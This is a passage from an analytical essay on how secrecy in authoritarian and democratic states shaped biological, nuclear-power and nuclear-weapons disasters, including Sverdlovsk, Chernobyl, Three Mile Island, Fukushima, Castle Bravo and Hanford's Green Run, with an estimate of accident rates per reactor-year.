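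American officials had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965, according to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a covert offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. This is a good example of the unilateralist's curse, because a few officials undermined the president's policy by acting without telling anyone else.

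Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet programme is the standard one, call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they also contend that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

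Still, the belief is unlikely to be the main explanation. The Soviet Union started its programme in 1928, when, by Leitenberg's account, no other country had one. From 1949 it repeatedly accused the United States of using biological weapons, and some Soviet officials knew the charges were false because they had fabricated them. Soviet intelligence never found an American programme after 1971. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the double agent's messages, although they are too late to show what Brezhnev and his colleagues believed in 1971.

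Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the Americans had stopped, but may not have passed the news on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects. This resembles the dictator's dilemma, except that the subordinates distorted the news out of self-interest as well as fear. Agencies in democracies also inflate threats, but a Soviet official who doubted the reports had no independent source to check them against, and no newspaper or legislature could take up the question. Sincere fear of the Americans might explain the decision of 1971, but it is a much weaker explanation for continuing the programme for another twenty years.

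### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Soviet officials said that the people who fell ill had eaten tainted meat. This was believable because anthrax had occurred among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city were dying of it at the time. In 1988, Soviet physicians repeated the false explanation to American scientists, but the death toll they reported, 64 out of 96 human cases, was almost right.

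Meselson, the biologist who had lobbied Kissinger, heard the physicians' account and thought it plausible, but wanted more evidence. Russia let him investigate on site in 1992. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) had to work without most of the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They started with a list of 68 dead people whose families the Russian government was compensating, and compared it with gravestones, notes from 42 autopsies and interviews with relatives. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They also traced 11 survivors.

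Next they worked out where patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 people they could place, 60 were in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km south from Compound 19 to the city limit. Six villages where livestock had died lay along the same line, the farthest 50 km away. Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind blew along this line for most of 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes that began next to the facility on 2 April. Tainted meat could not have produced this pattern. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that autopsies had separately shown that the victims inhaled the spores.

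Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, later sequenced bacterial DNA from two victims. They found an ordinary Russian strain with no sign of genetic engineering, so the disaster did not involve one of the modified germs that the expanded programme was meant to create. They also cite local sources who blamed the release on a mistake with safety filters during routine maintenance. Such a mistake could happen in any country, but the Soviet government chose to keep the accident secret.

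The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and by the end of that day at least 21 people had died. The city then set aside a hospital for the patients, gave antibiotics to their households and vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people it considered eligible. But it also put up posters about dangerous meat and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, which did nothing for people who had inhaled spores.

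Case data published by Meselson and colleagues suggest that an immediate warning could have saved a large share of the people who died, though nobody knows how many. Of the 50 people who died and whose date of first symptoms is given, 35 fell ill more than a week after the release. Doctors who knew about the leak would have had time to give many of them antibiotics before they became ill.

Reports of the epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980. In May 1992, 13 years after the outbreak, a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. The head of his disarmament committee still publicly doubted that the military was responsible.

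Inside the Soviet state, officials responded to the accident much sooner. The military soon closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Officials had reacted similarly in 1937, when a researcher at a weapons institute near Moscow unknowingly caught plague and took it into the city, where he and two other people died. Because the institute had endangered the capital, the Kremlin moved it to an island in a distant lake. In both cases the authorities moved the hazard to a place where fewer important people lived, much as selectorate theory would predict.

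### The smallpox outbreak at Aralsk

In 1971, ten people caught smallpox in an outbreak at Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Kazakhstan, and three of them died. Health officials contained it with quarantine and mass vaccination but did not report it to the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required them to. The outbreak was strange because the Soviet Union had eliminated endemic smallpox in 1936. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) published the secret Soviet report and suggested that the outbreak came from Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the same sea, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air.

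The first patient was a scientist on a research ship. The Soviet report proposed that she had caught smallpox ashore in one of three ports, or that the virus had come from Afghanistan. Yet nobody had reported cases in the republics between Afghanistan and Aralsk. Alan Zelicoff, a physician who interviewed her for the 2002 study, argued that she had inhaled virus from a weapons test. Petr Burgasov, a retired general and former senior figure in the Soviet programme, told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox test had caused deaths at Aralsk after a research boat came too close to the island, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster.

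The evidence that a weapons test caused the Aralsk smallpox outbreak is not conclusive. Burgasov did not give a year, and his reliability is in doubt because in 1988 he co-wrote a defence of the false Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Rigdon and Fricker, in *Smallpox Aralsk Incident*, call the evidence for a test circumstantial, and Relias Media's *Fear of airborne smallpox is behind push to vaccinate* describes Zelicoff's analysis as partly speculative. Zilinskas himself later dated the outbreak to 1972 and put the number of deaths at five.

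Soviet officials often concealed natural epidemics to protect the country's image, so the secrecy does not prove that the military had something to hide. Aralsk is therefore good evidence of concealment but weak evidence of reckless testing. Local doctors also stopped the outbreak after ten cases without publicity.

### How the secret came out

Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By the earlier calculation about leaks, a secret shared by 30,000 people has an even chance of surviving only if each person has no more than about a 1 in 43,000 chance of revealing it. Far fewer than 30,000 people could have revealed the whole secret, because most of Biopreparat's staff knew only about their own work. Even so, the secret lasted remarkably long.

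The United States and Britain asked the Soviet government in March 1990 to end its biological weapons programme, and their leaders and diplomats raised it up to fifteen times over the next year and a half. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but Politburo documents prove that he knew it did. His colleagues had been discussing whether to destroy the stockpiles since 1986, but destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Leitenberg adds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and that Gorbachev was politically weakest when the foreign pressure was greatest.

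A second senior defector, Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's deputy head. He writes in *Biohazard* that nearly every important government institution took part in the programme, and other insiders' accounts support this. Some of his claims about the weapons are more doubtful. He described plans to put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a system. Alibek later worked in American biodefence, an industry that benefits when the threat looks large. The case against the Soviet Union does not depend on him, because Pasechnik had already described the programme, about a dozen other scientists later gave interviews, and Politburo documents refer to it.

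Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the treaty, and promised to abolish it. He had also said he would dismiss the officials who ran it, but he did not. They obstructed foreign inspections until the talks collapsed. The three main military institutes have stayed closed to outsiders, and under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to denying that an offensive programme ever existed. Yeltsin had won a competitive election in 1991, but this did not give him or the voters control of the laboratories.

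### What democracies did in secret

American and British officials also exposed people to risk without telling them. In 1977, the US Army told the Senate that it had carried out 239 secret open-air tests between 1949 and 1969. Many released bacteria that army scientists believed to be harmless. In September 1950, a navy ship sprayed such bacteria over San Francisco. Within weeks, eleven patients at one hospital developed infections with a species used in the test. Doctors there had never seen the species before, and one patient, Edward Nevin, died. The army called the infections a coincidence, and the courts rejected his family's lawsuit.

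British scientists released bacteria over parts of southern England and in the London Underground. In 1952, a trawler called the *Carella* sailed through a cloud of live plague bacteria during trials off the Scottish coast. The navy followed the ship and listened for calls for medical help but never warned the crew. None of them is known to have fallen ill.

Elections and a free press did not protect people from the secret American tests. Residents of San Francisco waited about 26 years to learn of the 1950 test, twice as long as the people of Sverdlovsk waited for Yeltsin's admission. The San Francisco test did far less harm, with one disputed death compared with at least 66 in Sverdlovsk, partly because the Americans chose to take a smaller risk by using supposedly harmless bacteria over cities.

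The Soviet Union was more truthful than the United States about Japanese biological warfare. Unit 731 of the Japanese army had killed thousands of prisoners in biological warfare experiments. After the war, American officials gave its leaders immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data. In 1949, the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen for biological warfare, and American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda. Soviet motives were not pure either, since Zilinskas reports that information from captured members of the unit helped to revive the Soviet programme.

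Nixon's decision suggests that dividing power does not always make people safer. He could end the American programme without a vote in Congress, and the Joint Chiefs could not veto his decision. If every interested body had needed to agree, the programme might have survived. Gorbachev and Yeltsin each led a far more centralised state, yet neither got his military to give up its biological weapons work, and it is not certain that Gorbachev seriously tried.

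Outsiders could check whether American officials obeyed Nixon's order to end the programme. American and foreign reporters watched the army dispose of its stockpile. When CIA officials kept a small supply of toxin despite the order, a Senate committee exposed them in 1975. No Soviet legislature or newspaper could have exposed the General Staff in the same way.

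## Was the Chernobyl disaster caused by dictatorship?

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Writers often use the disaster as an example of what goes wrong in a dictatorship. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), for instance, blames a failure of simple safety measures made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling". That phrase refers to the official response after the explosion. It is harder to say whether dictatorship also helped to cause the explosion, because engineers and regulators in democracies have made similar mistakes.

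### How the reactor exploded

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Operators slow the reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which graphite sustains the reaction and water carries the heat away. The water also absorbs some neutrons, but steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils, the reaction can speed up and boil more water. Most of the world's power reactors do not behave like this.

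The control rods also had a flaw. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When an operator fully withdrew the rod, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Reinserting the rod replaced that water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons. An emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

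The danger depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. A Soviet commission gave the figures in a 1991 study, annexed to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. With the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, the legal minimum, it had only a weak effect for six seconds. With 7, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

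On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down after a power cut. They should have done this safety test before the reactor entered service in 1983. The regional grid controller asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at half power for hours. Soon after midnight its power fell to 30 megawatts, although the plan called for 700. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods to compensate. They got the power up to only 200 megawatts but went ahead with the test, with the equivalent of about eight rods in the core.

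The test began at 01:23:04, and four of the eight pumps started to slow. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that power was rising too fast. Six seconds after that, another alarm indicated that fuel channels had burst. The explosion threw aside the reactor's 2,000-tonne lid.

Nobody is certain what began the surge. The IAEA's advisers thought the slowing pumps had probably caused extra boiling and the rods had then made the surge much worse. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the automatic regulator had coped with the slowing pumps and that power had not risen. He had a personal stake in the answer, because a Soviet court had imprisoned him for the accident. But the advisers thought the exact trigger hardly mattered, because the rods could have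 caused such an accident whether or not they caused this one.

### Who knew about the flaw

Soviet engineers had more than ten years of warnings. From 1973, measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, showed that boiling sped up the reaction more as the fuel aged. In November 1975 an accident at the same reactor released radioactivity. The ministry responsible for the design appointed a commission, whose members understood that the design was at fault. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, and the ministry did not tell the people running other RBMK plants the real reason. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, called for an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody installed one until after Chernobyl.

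After the Leningrad accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International, new regulations required the chief engineer's permission to run a reactor with the equivalent of fewer than 26 control rods in the core, and a shutdown below 15. Chernobyl's staff thought the limits were there to help them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on keeping to those limits. They also could not easily check the number, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

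Engineers measured the rod flaw in late 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it, promised to change the design and proposed limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never made the change, and the operating instructions never included the limit. The IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten", partly because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

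This does not look much like the dictator's dilemma. Fear had not silenced the engineers, who described the flaw in writing and suggested remedies, and the missing warning should have gone down to the operators rather than up to the rulers. The Soviet commission concluded that the designers knew about the defects but had not worked out how bad the consequences could be. It blamed this partly on outdated Soviet computers, so technological backwardness may have contributed as well as dictatorship. The designers' efforts to get more energy out of each load of fuel also contributed, because they made the reactor so sensitive to boiling.

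Nobody outside the nuclear industry was in a position to object. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry that had designed the reactor. The regulator approved Chernobyl's design even though, as the commission later found, it broke at least nine articles of the Soviet Union's own nuclear safety regulations. There is no evidence that the Politburo weighed up the rod flaw and accepted the risk. The power that mattered was concentrated in the ministry, which also investigated accidents at the reactors it designed.

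Concealment continued after the explosion. On 1 May 1986, V. P. Volkov, a safety specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to his director that the reactor's design had caused the accident, and he soon sent the same explanation to the country's leaders. In June, an official scientific council put all the blame on the operators. In August, Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the staff had committed an extremely improbable series of violations. They also said that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, when no such rule existed. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that they admitted the danger from steam. But they did not mention the control rods' role in the accident, which Western analysts publicly suggested and Soviet experts confirmed only in 1987.

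Soviet engineers moved quickly after the explosion to make the remaining reactors safer. Within six weeks, they had announced that all the long rods would start 1.2 metres inside the core. They later fitted better rods and a new emergency system that worked within 2.5 seconds. The authorities lied about the error while correcting it, and they began correcting it only two and a half years after the 1983 tests and more than ten years after the Leningrad accident.

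### The delayed warning

About 49,000 people lived in Pripyat, the town beside the plant. The accident happened early on a Saturday, and children went to school that morning because nobody had warned their parents. Buses began to evacuate the town about 36 hours after the explosion. Secrecy was one reason for the delay, but radiation in the town was also at first below the level at which Soviet rules required evacuation. Even so, officials could easily have told people to stay indoors.

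The Soviet public heard nothing until the evening of Monday 28 April. That morning, fallout on workers' shoes had set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away. Swedish officials ruled out a Swedish leak and asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet television then broadcast a statement a few sentences long. The May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead three days later. The head of the IAEA obtained a promise of information when he visited Moscow on 9 May. Mikhail Gorbachev did not address the country until 14 May.

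The Soviet government had hidden the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for years, but it kept Chernobyl secret for less than three days, because the fallout reached other countries with radiation detectors and a free press.

Even a short delay in warning people did serious harm. The reactor released radioactive iodine, which cows took in from the grass and passed on in their milk. The iodine collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank it. Radioactive iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so warnings about milk are most useful in the first week or two. Many families in contaminated areas were not warned in time, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer, though few have died of it.

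The disaster helped weaken Soviet censorship. By 1989, newspapers were printing maps of the contamination, and campaigns against nuclear plants had become part of the independence movements in Ukraine and Lithuania. Gorbachev wrote in 2006 that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse. He may have exaggerated, since the obvious alternative cause was his own reforms.

### How many people died

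Bodanski (2004) lists 31 prompt deaths at Chernobyl and about 30,000 possible later deaths from cancer. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected governments, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 people would eventually die. The Forum's number covers about 600,000 of the most heavily exposed people, while the larger estimates also cover tens or hundreds of millions who received very small doses.

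Most of the range in estimated deaths comes from the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, even at very small doses. Suppose that, under this assumption, fallout gives each of 100 million people an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer. The expected toll is 10,000, but if such small doses are harmless, the true number is zero. No study could detect the difference, because about 16 million of those people would die of cancer anyway. Even the low estimates make Chernobyl far deadlier than any other accident at a nuclear power station.

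### Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American nuclear power station began on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. They also thought the system contained too much water because of a misleading gauge, and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and much of the core overheated.

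Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Derivan, the supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. There too, the valve stuck open and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. But the reactor was at only 9 percent power, and they stopped the leak after about 20 minutes.

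The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigated. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions and warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident elsewhere, but no instructions followed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the industry and the NRC often raised and studied safety problems without resolving them. The Soviet Union handled the problem with its control rods in the same way.

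Congress had created the NRC to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, since the Atomic Energy Commission had done both. The President's Commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the NRC and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

The public got poor information about the Three Mile Island accident. The utility played down the accident on the first day, and NRC officials later raised a false alarm that a hydrogen bubble might explode. The state's governor did not advise pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave until the third day. The commission blamed confusion and found no systematic attempt at a cover-up, although officials had not fully revealed the estimated damage to the core.

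The accident at Three Mile Island did very little physical harm because most of the radioactivity stayed inside the plant. The commission that investigated it cited a projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living nearby. Unlike Chernobyl, Three Mile Island had a strong containment building around the reactor, which probably saved lives. However, the explosion at Chernobyl was far more violent, and the Soviet commission thought there had been too little research to say how much a containment building would have helped there.

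### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

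TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could knock out all its power. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences, and gave the regulator the figure only four days before the disaster. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement much like the Soviet one before 1984.

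Japan's free press and elections did not prevent concealment either. In 2002, TEPCO admitted that it had falsified safety records at its plants for years. An engineer had reported some of the falsification to the government two years earlier, and officials had passed his name to the company. After the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, TEPCO's president told staff not to use the word "meltdown", and the company took two months to admit that one had happened. The government held back forecasts of where the fallout would go, and some evacuees fled into more contaminated areas.

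Still, the government ordered the first evacuation on the evening of the earthquake and extended it to 20 km the next day. Few if any people have died from the radiation, although the evacuation contributed to many deaths among the elderly and sick. Japan then replaced the regulator and shut down all its reactors for inspection. Many never restarted, and the IAEA's *Country Statistics* lists more Japanese reactor capacity as shut down than as operating. By contrast, the Soviet authorities restarted Chernobyl's three surviving reactors within two years, and independent Ukraine closed the last of them in 2000.

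### Accidents per reactor-year

Three severe accidents are too few to show which kind of government runs reactors more safely. A proper comparison also needs the reactor-years under each kind. The ages of the reactors listed in IAEA's *Age Distribution* add up to more than 13,000 years, and World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* gives a total of about 20,000 reactor-years for all civil experience. Neither total is split by regime. The size and age of national fleets suggest that autocracies account for very roughly 3,000 reactor-years: about 800 in the Soviet Union and its allies, 1,100 in Russia since 1991, 700 in China and 400 elsewhere. That leaves about 17,000 for democracies.

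A severe accident here means one that destroyed much of the core at a commercial power station. If such accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *λ*, the chance of at most one accident is e^(−*λ*)(1 + *λ*). This chance falls to 2.5 percent at *λ* = 5.57, so the upper limit on the autocracies' accident rate is 5.57 per 3,000 reactor-years. The other limits come from similar equations.

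| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years (approximate) | 3,000 | 17,000 |
| Severe accidents | 1 | 2 |
| Rate per 10,000 reactor-years | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.08 to 19 | 0.14 to 4.2 |

The autocracies' rate is 2.8 times the democracies' rate, but the 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from about 0.05 to 54, so the data are compatible with autocracies being far safer or far more dangerous. If both groups had the same underlying rate, the chance of at least one of the three accidents happening in an autocracy would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39 percent.

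The ratio of the autocracies' accident rate to the democracies' also depends heavily on how accidents are defined. Counting each melted core at Fukushima separately lowers the ratio to 1.4. Counting only accidents with very large releases leaves one accident in each group and raises the ratio to 5.7. Autocracies outside the Soviet bloc have had no severe accidents in about 2,200 reactor-years, but only 0.26 would be expected at the democracies' rate, so their record is weak evidence that they run reactors more safely.

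Smaller accidents would provide more data if everyone reported them. Seven of the eight "major" reactor accidents up to 1986 in Bodanski's table happened in democracies. But the table omits the 1975 accident at Leningrad, which released radioactivity, while including a fire that year at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which released none.

### What depended on the regime

Nuclear industries under both kinds of government ignored clear warnings. The stuck valve was known about 18 months before Three Mile Island, the control rod problem about two and a half years before Chernobyl, and TEPCO's tsunami estimate almost three years before Fukushima. In all three countries the regulator was too close to the industry, and people who should have acted assumed that the worst would not happen. These failures can clearly occur under an elected government.

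The Soviet system had more to do with the secrecy surrounding the Leningrad accident. Babcock & Wilcox failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse, but the ministry responsible for the RBMK gave a false explanation, and no court, newspaper or rival company could challenge it. If Chernobyl's operators had known why the rod limit mattered, they might well have stopped the test, so dictatorship plausibly contributed to the explosion. A stronger claim is hard to support, because the chief designer did tell the plants about the rods in 1983 and the plants did nothing.

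The regime's influence is clearest in what happened after the explosion. Officials did not inform a nearby town for a day and a half, and told the country nothing until another government had detected the fallout. American investigators published a thorough account of Three Mile Island after seven months, and a Japanese parliamentary commission published one on Fukushima after 16 months. The Soviet Union took about five years to produce an equally frank report on Chernobyl, and by then Gorbachev's reforms had made it much safer to criticise the state.

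## How did democracies behave when their nuclear work was secret?

Civilian reactors in the United States and Japan had weak regulators, but the public knew the reactors existed. Nuclear weapons programmes had far less outside scrutiny. For much of the Cold War, American and British officials made plutonium and tested bombs while most legislators and voters did not know the risks. If secrecy made these officials reckless, their record on weapons should look much like the Soviet one, and they should have been more careful in their open nuclear projects.

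### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion heated the surrounding air faster than the air lost energy, the reaction would spread around the world and kill everyone. The hydrogen in the oceans raised the same worry.

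Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meetings, soon found mistakes in Teller's calculations. Oppenheimer still went to consult Arthur Compton, who was in charge of that part of the bomb project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later description of his reaction: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of that had been more than about three in a million, though it is unclear how anyone could have calculated that chance.

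Emil Konopinski, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, set out the calculation with Teller and Cloyd Marvin in a secret report in 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy that electrons in the air would radiate away. Where they lacked data they assumed the worst, for instance that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. Even so, they found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. To make a large enough volume of air that hot, a bomb would have had to split about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium with perfect efficiency, whereas the first bomb split about one kilogram.

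The physicists had good reasons to go ahead with the first test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. But the report came a year after the test, and it still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe write in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that the physicists kept worrying until the test, and that they continued partly because they feared a German bomb. Shortly before the explosion, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether it would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico.

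Nobody outside the project reviewed the calculation. Only a few members of Congress knew the project existed, and there is no clear evidence that President Roosevelt or President Truman ever heard about the danger. Hitler, by contrast, apparently did hear about it. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. Speer is not a very reliable witness, and Germany failed to build a bomb for other reasons.

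### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, Los Alamos made a serious mistake about a different fusion reaction. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. They had treated lithium-7, which made up most of the bomb's lithium, as inert. But fast neutrons from the explosion split it and produced tritium, which fuses easily, so the bomb contained much more usable fuel than they had thought.

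The commanders learned a few hours before the test that the winds were becoming less favourable, but they did not postpone it. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls to the east. The military evacuated 28 American servicemen from one atoll the next day, and took another day to reach the people of Rongelap, who had received a much higher dose. Many of them had been vomiting, and they later suffered burns and lost hair. The United States governed the islands under a United Nations trusteeship, but the islanders had no vote in American elections.

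The news got out in three stages. On 9 March, a Cincinnati newspaper printed a letter from a soldier who had seen the evacuees. Two days later the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran the American nuclear programme, announced that a "routine" test had exposed some people to radiation and that they were well. Then a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, reached port with 23 sick men aboard, and a Tokyo newspaper reported it on 16 March. The boat's radio operator died that September.

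AEC chairman Lewis Strauss said the boat must have been well inside the danger zone, but it had been outside. Japanese scientists analysed the ash from the boat's deck, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat used their results to work out that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium, which made the fallout far worse than the AEC had implied. The AEC published its own account of the fallout in February 1955, almost a year after the test.

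Like the Soviet government after Chernobyl, the American government admitted the accident because the fallout had reached people it did not control. It hid the accident for only about ten days, partly because one of its soldiers could write to a newspaper. Protests against fallout then spread in Japan, Europe and the United States, and contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

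### Hanford and Mayak

The United States made much of its plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, and the Soviet Union built a similar plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown argues that the two plants had a great deal in common. Each government housed its permanent workers in a comfortable, subsidised town, where people put up with surveillance and secrecy in return for good schools and well-stocked shops. Much of the dirtiest work went to prisoners, soldiers and temporary workers, while farmers and villagers outside lived with the contamination. Brown estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over four decades. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.)

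The American record is well documented. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in 1994, found that Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, had refused to hold a practice evacuation because it would have compromised secrecy. In 1946, security agents took a Hanford biologist around nearby farms and introduced him as an animal expert from the Department of Agriculture. He pretended to test a device that measured the "health and vigor" of livestock while secretly measuring the iodine in their thyroids.

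Officials also reduced the danger without telling the public. When the AEC took over in 1947, its advisers concluded that the risks accepted during the war were not justified in peacetime. The plant's operators let the fuel cool longer and fitted scrubbers to the chimneys, and by 1949 daily iodine releases were a thousandth of their wartime peak.

The staff deliberately undid these precautions for one night. The Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off, and Hanford had become too clean to practise on. On 25 October 1949, representatives of the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran the site, agreed to what became known as the Green Run. Early on 3 December, workers processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, with the scrubbers switched off. Because iodine-131 decays quickly, this fuel contained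 roughly 600 times as much of it as fuel that had cooled for 90 days. Without the scrubbers, about ten times as much of that iodine went up the chimney.

ACHRE put the release at about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, although a later analysis put it nearer 11,000. The National Park Service compares the 8,000 with about 15 curies from Three Mile Island. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, gives a total of almost 28,000 curies, including other gases.

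The plan called for dry weather and a wind that would dilute the gas before it reached the ground. Jack Healy, a safety specialist at the plant, decided to go ahead although the weather was wrong, and later said that nobody had pressed him. The cloud hung over the area for days. Iodine on nearby vegetation was up to 400 times the limit meant to protect livestock. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the danger to the staff negligible, but wrote that his safety division would resist a repeat. Nobody at the plant yet knew that milk was the main route by which iodine reaches people.

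ACHRE could not establish that the test had been very useful. The Air Force's classified histories of its nuclear intelligence work do not mention it. Congress did not approve the test and nobody living downwind knew about it, so the public had about as little say in the decision as the Soviet public had in Soviet ones.

Officials kept quiet about such work to avoid bad publicity as well as to protect military secrets. Between 1949 and 1952, the army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum in 65 tests of radiological weapons in Utah. A briefing paper for Truman called the risk negligible, but warned of "an adverse public reaction" if people found out too soon. The head of the safety panel thought it essential to keep uranium prospectors with Geiger counters away from the site. In 1954, Hanford officials discussed closing parts of the Columbia River to fishing, but issued no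 warning, partly because they feared the publicity.

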